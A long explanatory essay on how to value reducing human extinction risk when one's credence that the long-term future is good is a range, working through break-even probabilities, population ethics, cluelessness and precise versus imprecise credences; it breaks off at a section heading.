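# Valuing extinction risk reduction when the credence that the future is good is a range

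## The question and the ideas it needs

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out and leaves no successors. Many philosophers and philanthropists who compare ways of doing good rank reducing this risk above reducing poverty or disease. Their main reason is that an enormous number of people may live in the future if humanity survives the next century or so, and extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as ending current ones.

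This reasoning works only if the later lives are good on balance. Suppose a careful person reviews the available evidence and can narrow the probability that the long-term future will be good only to a range, say 40 to 60 per cent. Survival has positive expected value at some probabilities in that range and negative expected value at others. The question is how such a person should value a reduction in extinction risk.

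### The standard argument

The case for reducing extinction risk relies on expected value, which is the average of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A raffle ticket that has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £200, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of £2. Similarly, a tiny chance of preventing a huge loss can have a higher expected value than a certain but modest gain.

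Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supplies the numbers. He assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) of roughly a century each. Now take a project that lowers the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a change in probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives 10⁸, so in expectation the project is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom also considers a future in which minds run on computers, with at least 10⁵² lives, and gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Even then, a cut of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point comes to 10³⁰ lives. (He prints 10²⁰, which looks like a slip and makes no difference to his point.)

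He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would prevent the rest of human history.

The background idea is longtermism. Andreas Mogensen's working paper *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) formulates it as the claim that differences in expected value between our options come almost entirely from good and bad outcomes spread over the long term. A town laying out its streets is a small-scale example. The cost of the paving matters for a few years and the layout for centuries, so a planner who counts every year equally will care mostly about the layout. Longtermism in this sense is a claim about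 where most of the value lies, and that value could be positive or negative.

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives also leaves open whether the future is good, because it counts lives without measuring their value. To convert the count into value, he explicitly makes the simplifying assumptions that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that this value adds up across lives, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He thinks future lives could be considerably better than present ones. He calls the badness of extinction "a reasonable supposition in most cases" rather than treating it as true by definition.

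So the argument depends on the sign of the future: whether the total value of the long-term future, given human survival, lies above or below zero, where zero is the value of there being no such future. A family shop makes a fair model. One bad winter costs the owners a season's takings. Closing for good costs them every later season, and whether they lose by it depends on whether those seasons would have made money. The more seasons lie ahead, the more closing costs them if the shop is profitable, and the more it saves them if it is not. In the same way, the sheer size of the future magnifies the case for survival if the future is good and the case against it if the future is bad. (Whether a negative total could ever make it right to neglect the risk, let alone to raise it, is a further moral question.)

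The premise matters more for extinction risk than for existential risk, the wider category that Bostrom writes about. Existential risk also covers futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches technological maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair. Reducing existential risk as a whole therefore includes making survival go better. Reducing extinction risk alone makes survival more likely, which raises the probability of dismal futures as well as good ones.

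### Credences, precise and imprecise

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain looks likely might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. The number depends on the person's evidence as well as the weather. In Bostrom's example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside a cave, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for decisions, even if it is empty.

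Evidence does not always support a single probability. Consider the chance that a friend's new restaurant will still be open in five years. 5% seems too low and 95% too high, but there may be no reason to prefer one figure between 40% and 60% to another. An imprecise credence represents this state of mind with the whole range from 40% to 60%.

A range for one claim is not enough, though, because beliefs about different claims are connected. Anyone who thinks the restaurant is more likely to survive should also think its cook is more likely to keep her job. The formal model therefore uses probability functions, each of which gives a number to every claim. The representor is the set of all the functions that represent the person's beliefs. It is like a panel of weather forecasters, each with a full and consistent set of forecasts, none of whom the evidence rules out. In Mogensen's notation,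 if R is the representor, the person's confidence in a claim p is the set {Pr(p) : Pr ∈ R}, which contains every number that a function in R gives to p.

The members of this panel have no weights. If they did, averaging their forecasts would give a single precise credence again.

### One half and a range around one half

In ordinary talk, people express both a credence of exactly 0.5 and a range from 0.4 to 0.6 as "I don't know", but the difference matters a great deal for decisions.

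Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives a clear example of a precise credence. If all you know is that someone is about to flip a coin, your evidence for heads and tails is the same, and any credence other than one half seems arbitrary. Suppose you can have either £10 if the coin lands heads, or £10 and a penny if it lands tails. The extra penny makes the second bet better. Now suppose the bets are on the restaurant instead, and you can have either £10 if it survives, or £10 and a penny if it closes. At a credence of 0.6 in survival, the first bet is worth about £2 more in expectation. At 0.4, the second is worth about £2 more, and the penny changes neither ranking.

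The long-term future behaves in the same way when the stakes are equal. Let a good future be worth +V and a bad one −V, and let p be the credence that the future is good, given survival. Then survival has an expected value of

pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V.

At p = 0.5 this is exactly zero. The long-run effects of a project that cuts extinction risk then neither add to its value nor reduce it, so any near-term benefit is enough to favour it.

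If the credence that the future is good ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the value of survival ranges from −0.2V to +0.2V. If V is 10¹⁶ lives and the project cuts the risk by 10⁻⁸, as in Bostrom's example, its long-run effect ranges from minus 20 million lives to plus 20 million. If the project also saves a thousand people now, the limits become −19,999,000 and +20,001,000. The thousand lives still count, but they no longer determine whether the project's total effect is positive, because the long-run effects do not cancel.

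Taking the midpoint and treating p as 0.5 requires a reason to give the low end and the high end equal weight. We have such a reason for the coin, because the evidence bears on its two sides in the same way, but we don't have one for the restaurant.

Options can sometimes be ranked even when the credence is a range. If the project saved 30 million people now instead of a thousand, it would have a higher expected value than doing nothing on every function in the representor. When the functions disagree, the choice depends on the decision rule. A rule that compares options only by their lowest expected value would reject the project that saves a thousand. A rule that ranks two options only when all the functions agree would leave that project and doing nothing unranked.

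### How the question arose

Philosophers came to this problem by studying much smaller acts. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman attacked consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which an act's rightness depends only on its consequences. He argued that acts that affect which people come to exist have massive and unpredictable effects, because each new person has descendants and alters the lives of others. The foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total, so a consequentialist can hardly ever tell whether an act is right.

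Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021), quotes Lenman's illustration. Around 100 BC, a bandit in what is now southern Germany destroys a village but, on a whim, spares one pregnant woman. If she is an ancestor of Hitler, then Hitler's victims are also victims of the bandit's mercy. An MIT course handout, *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), gives the argument's conclusion. If rightness depends on actual consequences, it is almost impossible to know whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we plainly can know this, so the theory must be false.

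Shiller himself doubts the premise about massive effects. He argues that if genuinely random events are common enough, any two ordinary acts will leave open much the same range of possible futures, just as moving one card before a fair shuffle doesn't change the odds of any draw. This argument may resolve the bandit case, but it helps little with extinction, because later chance events are unlikely to undo it.

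Greaves grants Lenman part of his case. The unforeseen effects of helping an old lady across the road do not fade like ripples on a pond, and they are very unlikely to cancel out in fact. She compares them to a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps: after 10,000 steps, each forward or back at random, a walker is on average about 80 steps away. In expectation, however, the effects do cancel. Helping might lead to outcome E₁ and not helping to E₂, or it might be the other way round. For every story in which the help leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, an equally plausible story has the refusal leading there. If both pairings get the same credence c, their contribution to the difference in expected value is

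c(V(E₁) − V(E₂)) + c(V(E₂) − V(E₁)) = 0.

Lenman had rejected this move because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that claims equally supported by the evidence should get equal credence. The rule leads to contradictions if it is unrestricted. An unseen book is either red or not red, which suggests a credence of one half in red, but it is also red, blue, green or some other colour, which suggests a much lower credence. Greaves answers that such puzzles refute only the unrestricted principle, and that mirror-image stories about old ladies are a clear case where some narrower version holds. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), had defended indifference differently. She thought that nobody can justify it independently, but that practical rationality as a whole would fail without it.

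Greaves argues that other choices lack this symmetry. In these cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons on both sides about an act's long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them. She tentatively suggests that a rational agent might then need imprecise credences, keeping every probability function that the evidence supports equally. She also allows that the sceptic may be right, and that each person should simply settle on a precise credence.

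In a 2021 paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Mogensen adds a decision rule called maximality, which permits an act unless a single alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. He argues that an impartial donor who follows this rule need not prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to critically ill children. He does not insist on the rule, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he cannot find a decision theory that gives due weight to the long run and to the depth of our uncertainty and still supports those rankings.

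Mogensen also expects that maximality will not oblige anyone to work on extinction risk, but because he doubts the evidence that such work achieves its aims. The reason at issue here is the range of credences about whether survival is good, which can remain even if a project is certain to lower the risk by the stated amount.

### What an evaluator has to settle

Someone who wants to value a particular cut in extinction risk under these conditions has five things to settle, and the order matters.

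1. The comparison comes first: how large the cut is, what else the same resources could do, and how much a good and a bad future are worth relative to extinction. Until these are fixed, a range of credences has no implications. A range from 0.6 to 0.8 makes survival good throughout if the two futures are equally large in value, but gives both signs if the bad one is three times as large.
2. Next comes the range itself. The evaluator has to decide whether the evidence about the future is more like the coin or more like the restaurant, and if it is like the restaurant, how far the credences spread.
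3. If the range includes both signs, the evaluator needs a decision rule, and as the project that saves a thousand people shows, reasonable-looking rules part ways there.
4. Real choices offer more than two options, and people can combine options or wait and choose again later. A verdict on one pair may not survive the addition of a third.
5. Last comes the moral verdict. A ranking by expected value, or the lack of one, does not by itself fix what anyone ought to do about a threat to everyone alive.

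## Stating the comparison and finding the break-even probability

### What to fix first

The evaluator has to define the comparison before putting numbers into it. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares histories that share our actual past and differ in whether humans die out at or before some date. Whether life on Earth was worth starting is a separate question.

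The date can be near, such as 2100. The evaluator assumes survival until 2100 and considers everything that might follow, whether extinction in 2101 or another billion years of history. Mogensen gives two reasons for preferring a near date: we have more control over survival in the near term, and the present era may be unusually dangerous because we have the power to destroy ourselves but lack the institutions to live safely with that power.

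A near date also makes it easier to say who counts as human. Over a few decades, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* and the end of humanity in any sense we might care about are nearly the same event. Over a million years, *Homo sapiens* could die out while humanity survived in some other sense, for instance as minds copied from human brains and run on computers. The right definition then depends on why survival matters. Someone who wants to preserve humanity as an existing thing of value will look for descendants who resemble us in body and mind, while someone who mainly wants good values to govern the future could accept very strange descendants, provided they became strange for the right reasons.

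Although the question is about human survival, the total includes every being whose interests matter, including wild and farmed animals, and digital minds if they have moral status. Some people expect digital minds to dominate the sum, because software is easy to copy and such minds might feel far better or worse than any animal can. Others think this is too speculative to count for much.

Including animals changes what zero means. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related species, so the alternative to a human future is a world of wild animals rather than an empty one. G and B should therefore measure what a human future adds to that world or takes away from it. A moderately happy human future could come out as bad if it displaced an enormous number of contented animals, and as good if wild animals mostly suffer. (An extinction that left machines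 in charge would need a different baseline again.)

The comparison also depends on what survival would look like if a project prevented extinction. Mogensen borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a bus kills a young woman who has stepped off the kerb. If we imagine her surviving with as little else changed as possible, she lives a few more weeks with terrible injuries, and her death hardly seems a loss. McMahan instead imagines that the crash never happened. For extinction, this means comparing the end of humanity with a history in which the pandemic or war never struck. This removes many ruined worlds from the survival side of the comparison. That seems right for a project that prevents pandemics but wrong for one that builds refuges, since the people in them would inherit a ruined world. The credence that their future is good should probably be lower.

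### The formula

Let q be the probability of extinction by the chosen date, and let a project lower it to q − d. The cut d is absolute, so bringing a 10 per cent risk down to 9 per cent makes d equal to 0.01. Set the value of extinction at zero. If humanity survives, the people alive now escape an early death, which is worth N. The long-term future also follows, and it is worth G with credence p and −B with credence 1 − p. In expectation, then, survival is worth

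pG − (1 − p)B + N.

Without the project, survival has a probability of 1 − q. With it, the probability is 1 − q + d. Subtracting one expected value from the other leaves the value of the project:

d[pG − (1 − p)B + N].

The starting risk q has dropped out. Setting the bracket to zero and collecting the terms in p gives the break-even probability:

p = (B − N)/(G + B).

Reducing extinction risk has positive expected value if the credence that the future is good is above the break-even point, and negative expected value if it is below. The size of the reduction does not affect the break-even point, but it multiplies the expected gain or loss.

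The two-future model gives the right answer for any number of possible futures if G is the average value of the good ones, weighted by their probabilities, and −B is the corresponding average for the bad ones. The model does assume that all these values fit on one scale and can be added, which some moral theories deny. An evaluator with a representor also has to apply the formula once for each probability function, and G and B could differ between functions, as p does.

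### The running case

The running case is a foundation with 100 million dollars. It can fund a project that cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million, or it can save 20,000 people now at 5,000 dollars each. A good future and a bad future are equally large, with G = B = 10¹⁶ lives, the figure Bostrom derived for a billion years on Earth. Saving everyone now alive is worth N = 8 billion lives. The foundation's credence that the future is good runs from 0.4 to 0.7.

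The prices are stipulated, but the form of the comparison is standard. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) uses distributing antimalarial bednets to set an approximate upper limit on how much near-term good a given sum can do. The running case also stipulates that saving the 20,000 people has no long-run effects, which nobody knows to be true of a real charity.

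The break-even probability is

(10¹⁶ − 8 × 10⁹)/(2 × 10¹⁶) = 0.4999996.

The 8 billion people alive now pull it below one half by only four parts in ten million. Across the foundation's range, the cut has these values:

| Credence in a good future | Expected value of the cut, in lives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1,999,992,000 |
| 0.5 | +8,000 |
| 0.6 | +2,000,008,000 |
| 0.7 | +4,000,008,000 |

Beating zero is not enough, because the same money could save 20,000 people. At a credence of exactly 0.5 the cut is worth 8,000 lives, so saving people now is better. In general, to beat an alternative worth A, the credence has to exceed

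(B − N + A/d)/(G + B),

which here is 0.5000006. Only in the tiny interval between 0.4999996 and 0.5000006 is the project better than nothing and worse than the alternative. Everywhere else in the foundation's range, the long-run effects settle the comparison, and they settle it in opposite directions at the two ends.

### Why one half is not special

The break-even probability is near one half here only because G equals B. When N is tiny compared with both and B is r times G, the break-even probability is about r/(1 + r).

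Suppose B is ten times G, with G still at 10¹⁶ lives. The break-even probability rises to about 0.91, which is above every credence the foundation considers reasonable (0.4 to 0.7). The expected value of the cut is therefore negative across that range, from minus 56 billion lives at 0.4 to minus 23 billion at 0.7. If instead G is ten times B, the break-even probability is about 0.09 and the expected value is positive across the range.

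The foundation's range contains the break-even probability only if B is between two thirds and seven thirds of G. Outside those limits, the evaluator can know the sign of the project's expected value even when very unsure whether the future will be good.

### How population ethics moves G and B

We need a theory of population ethics to turn a description of who lives, and how well, into a total. To see how much the total depends on the theory, suppose that the good and bad futures contain the same number of people, and that lifetime welfare is +10 for everyone in the good future and −10 for everyone in the bad one. N is again small enough to ignore.

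| View | Value per person, good future | Value per person, bad future | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | +10 | −10 | 0.50 |
| Critical level of +2 | +8 | −12 | 0.60 |
| Critical level of +4 | +6 | −14 | 0.70 |
| Critical level of −2 | +12 | −8 | 0.40 |
| Misery counts double | +10 | −20 | 0.67 |

Total utilitarianism judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare. It gives the most straightforward case for survival, since each additional happy life improves the outcome by the same amount however many there already are. Its best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

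Critical-level utilitarianism avoids that result by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. A life then has to be better than barely worth living to count as an improvement. Mogensen points out that most animals would probably fall below the critical level even if their lives are worth living. Their existence would then count as a loss, and the human tendency to wipe them out would no longer count much against us. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy in which copied minds that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. A total utilitarian might think this future excellent, but a high enough critical level makes it a catastrophe. A change of theory can thus alter p as well as G and B, because it reclassifies some good futures as bad.

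Average utilitarianism can instead lower the break-even probability. When many beings exist whatever we do, it ranks additions to the population roughly as a critical-level view would if its critical level were those beings' average welfare. Most beings with moral status so far have been wild animals, and there are some reasons to fear that their average welfare is below zero. If so, adding even people with mildly bad lives would raise the average. Most population ethicists find this implication implausible and take it as a reason to reject the theory.

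The last row of the table gives extra weight to suffering. Prioritarianism does this by holding that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which makes a life at −10 worse than a life at +10 is good. Negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight, so no amount of future happiness can make up for suffering, and optimism about G doesn't strengthen the case for survival. But even this theory doesn't straightforwardly favour human extinction, since animals would go on suffering without us.

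Other theories, such as the procreation asymmetry, leave no number to enter for G. The asymmetry is the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen argues that this doesn't imply that G is zero, or that extinction is preferable whenever anyone in the future would be miserable. Suppose Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok at 1 is neutral, so the result is no worse. Giving both of them 4 is better than 5 and 1, because the total is higher and the shares are equal. So the world with both at 4 is not worse than the world with Afryea alone, even though she has lost 1 and the only other change is the addition of a supposedly neutral life. Adding a neutral life can therefore keep a loss from making the world worse, and it can likewise keep a gain from making the world better. On this view, survival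 and extinction might be impossible to rank even for someone with exact probabilities.

### A baseline with precise probabilities

*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint that has not passed peer review, works through the same problem with precise credences. It defines strong axiological cluelessness as complete ignorance about the value of the future thousands of years or more from now, and weak axiological cluelessness as ignorance serious enough that a wise person would allow for it when making decisions.

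His case for ignorance comes mostly from the record of forecasting. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Population and climate projections rarely extend much beyond a century. Yet the usual estimates of the future's value assume that lives will be good, on average, for somewhere between 100 million and 10 billion years.

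Under strong cluelessness, Kruus gives good and bad futures a credence of 50 per cent each and treats them as equally large. The long-run terms then cancel, leaving only dN. In the running case, dN is the 8,000 lives in the table, which is fewer than 20,000, so the foundation should save the 20,000.

Kruus then applies the idea to an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017). Their paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considers a $250 billion programme that would lower this century's risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent of its value. They took estimates of the risk from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, an assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, and a statistical extrapolation of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks. The cost per life-year is the price of the programme divided by the product of the risk, the 1 per cent cut and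 the number of life-years at stake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the number of life-years at 10¹⁶. Under strong cluelessness, Kruus replaces it with 4 × 10¹¹, which is 50 years for each of 8 billion people.

In his printed results, he enters 0.99 (the share of the risk that remains) into the formula instead of 0.01 (the share removed), which makes his costs 99 times too low. He also prints the lowest survey figure as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. The last column corrects both errors.

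| Basis of the risk estimate | Risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Strong cluelessness, as printed | Strong cluelessness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $32 to $126 | $3,125 to $125,000 |
| Pathogen research | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | $31 to $1,600 | $7,891 to $394,571 | $781,000 to $39 million |
| Wars and terrorism | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | $18 to $50 | $4,509 to $12,626 | $446,000 to $1.25 million |

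His benchmark is 100 dollars per life-year, the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost at the best global health charities. Five of the six original estimates beat it. Under strong cluelessness, one of his printed figures still beats it but none of the corrected figures do, so correcting the error strengthens his conclusion here.

The correction weakens Kruus's argument about weak cluelessness. He calculates that a 50.1 per cent credence in a good future would bring four of the six estimates under 100 dollars, and he concludes that the case for reducing the risk is quite robust once we deny total ignorance. Entering the 1 per cent cut correctly raises the required credence to about 66 per cent if the future is either wholly good or wholly bad, and to about 81 per cent on his own assumption, which spreads the probability evenly over mixtures of good and bad lives. A credence range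 of 0.4 to 0.7 includes the first figure but lies entirely below the second.

Both are far higher than the 0.5000006 needed in the running case because risk reduction is much more expensive here. At the decisive risk estimate, 8 × 10⁻⁵, the programme's 250 billion dollars buys a cut of 8 × 10⁻⁷. At the running case's price, the same money would buy over 3,000 times as much. The term A/d in the second threshold is therefore large for the biosecurity programme, at nearly a third of G. How far the credence must exceed one half thus depends heavily on the cost of reducing risk, which is very uncertain.

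### The size of the future

Kruus also calculates how likely a good future must be for the future as a whole to have an expected value of at least 10¹⁴ lives. He picks that number because it is the lowest estimate that supporters of longtermism have used to argue that the value is astronomical. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper derives it from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century.

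| Size of the future population | Probability of a good future needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁵⁸ | 50.0000000000001% |
| 10²⁴ | 50.00000001% |
| 10¹⁸ | 50.01% |
| 10¹⁴ | 100% |
| 30 billion | Out of reach |

(The entry for 10⁵⁸ looks like a limit of computer precision. The true excess over 50 per cent is almost thirty orders of magnitude smaller.)

The table gives 100 per cent for a future of 10¹⁴ lives because such a future can't be worth 10¹⁴ lives unless all of them are good. This is not the break-even probability, which is the credence needed to justify reducing extinction risk. With G = B = 10¹⁴ in the running case, the break-even probability is just under one half. At a credence of 0.7, the cut in risk is worth about 40 million lives, or 2,000 times the alternative. At 0.4, it is worth about minus 20 million lives.

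The smallest population in the table, which comes from a projection of long-run depopulation, does change the result. With G = B = 30 billion, the present generation is large enough relative to the future to lower the break-even probability to about 0.37. The cut then has positive value across the foundation's whole range, from 2,000 lives at 0.4 to 20,000 at 0.7. However, it never does better than saving people now, and matches it only at 0.7.

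### From ignorance to 50 per cent

The result for strong cluelessness depends on the credence being exactly one half. In the running case, even a credence of 0.500001 reverses the ranking. It therefore matters whether ignorance can justify such a precise figure.

Kruus argues that every possible long-term future has an equally plausible counterpart of the opposite value, a dystopia for each utopia. He relies on Greaves's defence of indifference for mirror-image stories. But her stories about the old lady have the same outcomes and differ only in which act leads to which. A utopia and a dystopia are different kinds of world, and much of what we know makes one more or less likely relative to the other. People try to bring about futures they want, and few want misery, which is some evidence for a good future. People also keep billions of farmed animals in poor conditions because it is cheap,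 which is some evidence for a bad one. These considerations don't have equal weight just because they may be very hard to compare.

The forecasting record gives us good reason to be less confident about distant events, but it doesn't show that the remaining evidence is evenly balanced. Kruus himself assumes, for the sake of argument, that total welfare has been rising. That trend might break at any time, so it is weak evidence about the next million years, but even weak evidence could move a credence by one part in a million.

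The symmetry also has to be around the break-even point. Suppose we know so little that we spread our credence evenly over every level of average welfare from −10 to +10. For a total utilitarian, the expected value of the future is then zero. With a critical level of +2, the same spread gives a good future only a 40 per cent chance and makes the expected value −2 per person. If a world without humans would be full of suffering animals, the break-even point moves again. Our credence cannot be symmetrical around all of these points at once, and, as in the puzzle of the unseen book, ignorance gives us no reason to choose one over another.

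Others have rejected a similar assumption, that the good and bad effects we can't estimate without judgment calls cancel out. According to *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, every academic paper its author knows of that assesses this assumption rejects it. But that is one person's reading of the literature, and Kruus defends indifference only for total ignorance. He also allows that a reader who finds his conclusion absurd could give up either strong cluelessness or the principle of indifference. Someone who gives up the principle and still can't weigh the evidence has no reason to settle on 50 per cent, and may need a range.

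## Deciding whether a range is warranted and how wide it is

In the running case, we assume that the foundation's credence in a good future ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. A real evaluator would have to argue that the evidence doesn't support a single number, then justify the range's endpoints.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cluelessness simple when each unforeseeable effect an act might have is as likely as its opposite, so that these effects cancel in expectation. Helping an old lady across the road is an example.

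Cluelessness about two acts, A₁ and A₂, is complex when it meets three conditions:

- CC1: there are some reasons to expect that A₁'s unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be much better than A₂'s.
- CC2: there are also some reasons to expect the reverse.
- CC3: it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the distribution of malaria nets. Saving a child adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may add descendants, although parents tend to have fewer children when child mortality falls. If the net effect is a larger population, there are serious arguments both that this is bad and that it is good. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, because they appeal to different facts. Greaves adds that there is no remotely plausible principle on which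 we should be 50 per cent confident in a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

To apply the test to extinction, let A₁ be funding work to reduce the risk and A₂ be leaving the risk alone. We face simple cluelessness about much of what would follow survival. We have no idea which tyrants and great doctors will be born in 2400, but nothing we know favours the tyrants over the doctors. The relevant reasons concern the general tendencies of a civilisation that lasts, such as whether it becomes richer, how it treats the weak, and how often it fights.

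### Evidence on the sign of the future

The case for expecting a good future starts from growing wealth and growing moral concern. People have become much better at feeding themselves and curing disease, and over the centuries many have extended their concern from their own tribe to other humans and, to some extent, to animals. If both trends continue, later generations will have the means to make life good and will want to do so for more kinds of beings.

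Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, develop this case by asking what future generations will value. They argue, roughly, that our descendants will tend to have values that we would endorse on reflection, that these values will favour the welfare of sentient beings, and that better technology will let our descendants act on them. They reject the more obvious method of adding up the welfare of everything alive today and projecting the total forward. That total would mostly measure the welfare of wild animals, and it would be weak evidence of what an advanced civilisation would choose to create.

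Much depends on how we define a good future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that we should try to satisfy the moral preferences we would have after ideal reflection. If our descendants reflect well and reach the same preferences, the future they build will almost automatically look good by that standard. This conclusion is less secure if careful people would end up with different values, or if those who hold power never reflect.

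They also argue that survival is more valuable because another species, or an alien civilisation, might take over if we died out. This holds if our replacements would do worse than we would. If our replacements would behave much as we do, survival would change little, and both G and B would shrink. They add that preventing a catastrophe can have very long-term effects even if the catastrophe would not have caused extinction. That matters for real projects but not for the running case, in which the foundation buys only a cut in extinction risk.

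Factory farming is the most concrete evidence against optimism about the future. Over roughly the past hundred years, industrial societies have greatly increased the number of animals they breed for slaughter, many of them in miserable conditions. These societies were also growing richer and, in other respects, more humane, so the trends that support optimism have coincided with a vast increase in suffering.

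Digital minds could repeat the pattern on a larger scale. A future society might use programs as tools, as subjects in scientific simulations or as characters in entertainment, and might not notice that these programs suffer. Conflict is another worry, whether through war or threats to harm large numbers of beings. An authoritarian state with a decisive lead in technology might also make its moral blind spots permanent.

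One reply to these worries is that the best futures seem more likely than the worst. Futures with that much value or suffering would probably have to be created on purpose, and many people want happiness while very few want misery for its own sake. This argument is reasonable but limited, because factory farming shows that suffering can grow very large even when no one is aiming for it.

An essay from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, lists many further considerations, including the nature of digital minds and where the zero point of value lies.

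People who study these arguments can reach quite different credences. In 2022, five people with little background in the subject criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article as a training exercise, and each ended by stating a credence that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Three gave 85 per cent, 55 per cent (assuming classical utilitarianism) and 50 per cent. A fourth gave 95 per cent for reducing extinction risk from AI and 75 per cent for other causes. The fifth gave 75 per cent for actual efforts taken as a whole, but only 30 per cent for a hypothetical button that lowered the risk of extinction and changed nothing else.

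These figures are credences that the expected value is positive, not credences that the future will be good. Someone could be 85 per cent sure that the expected value is positive while thinking a good future only slightly more likely than a bad one. The lowest figure was for the hypothetical button, which is the closest match to the running case. Five people with five different numbers are not equivalent to one person with an imprecise credence, although their disagreement suggests that a careful reader of the evidence need not accept any one of the numbers. One participant in *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the value of the future given survival seems positive, "but not robustly".

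The question of whether the future will be good clearly meets CC1 and CC2. It also seems to meet CC3, because nobody has a method for weighing two centuries of moral progress against a century of factory farming, or either against conjectures about digital minds. People disagree about what a rational person should do about this.

### The case for a best guess

A defender of precise credences can accept all this evidence and still insist that the credence should be a single number. The sceptic in Greaves's paper does so, and adds that complex cluelessness is not special and that the discomfort it causes has no rational basis.

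Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, finds this answer too glib but keeps the precise numbers. He thinks a single best guess isn't falsely precise if it comes with a warning that it is deeply uncertain. The depth of that uncertainty is reflected in the credence's resilience, which is how well it would hold up under further evidence or thought. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 5,500 times in 10,000 tosses has a resilient credence of about 0.55 in heads. Someone who has walked past a friend's restaurant once might also give it a 0.55 chance of surviving, but an evening reading its accounts could move that to 0.2 or 0.9.

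In Lewis's terms, simple cluelessness is resilient uncertainty, and complex cluelessness is a fragile credence that we have reasonable prospects of improving. If the foundation settled on 0.55 after five minutes' thought, its mistake would be to stop thinking so soon when so much depends on the answer, not to give a precise figure. If it had only five minutes, or if a thousand years of study would not have changed the figure, it should act on 0.55.

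He also doubts that people are ever neutral across a wide range. He might consider both 0.05 and 0.7 as the chance of rain tomorrow, but one will usually seem more reasonable to him, and he thinks it is better to use such impressions, however rough, than to discard them.

Lewis's main evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017, he estimated a 10 per cent chance that another member state of the European Union would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, though he knew very little about the politics of the 27 countries involved. None scheduled one, which gave him a Brier score of 0.02. This score adds up the squared errors on each possible answer, so a perfect forecast gets 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 across all his forecasts, and the median forecaster on the same questions averaged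 about 0.32. So people who make quick, precise guesses about complicated matters tend to beat chance. A forecaster with a wide range of credences might have declined good bets that could be identified from these guesses.

Lewis accepts that geopolitical questions are easier than questions about the far future, and that nobody can score forecasts about the far future. But he thinks the difference is one of degree, because geopolitical forecasters also have to go beyond their data. For example, if newspapers report that the White House chief of staff's position is insecure, forecasters can't use statistics to work out whether to raise the chance that he leaves from 10 per cent to 11 or to 67.

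In the running case, with G equal to B, any credence above 0.5000006 favours cutting the risk, so even a slight ability to guess the direction correctly would be enough for this argument to succeed. But we still need some reason to believe that our guesses about the far future are right more often than chance. In geopolitics, forecasters have that reason because thousands of questions have been resolved, and they have also learned from those questions which habits of thought work. No question about the long-term future has ever been resolved, so we can't tell whether the same habits help or mislead there.

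### Why a best guess may be arbitrary

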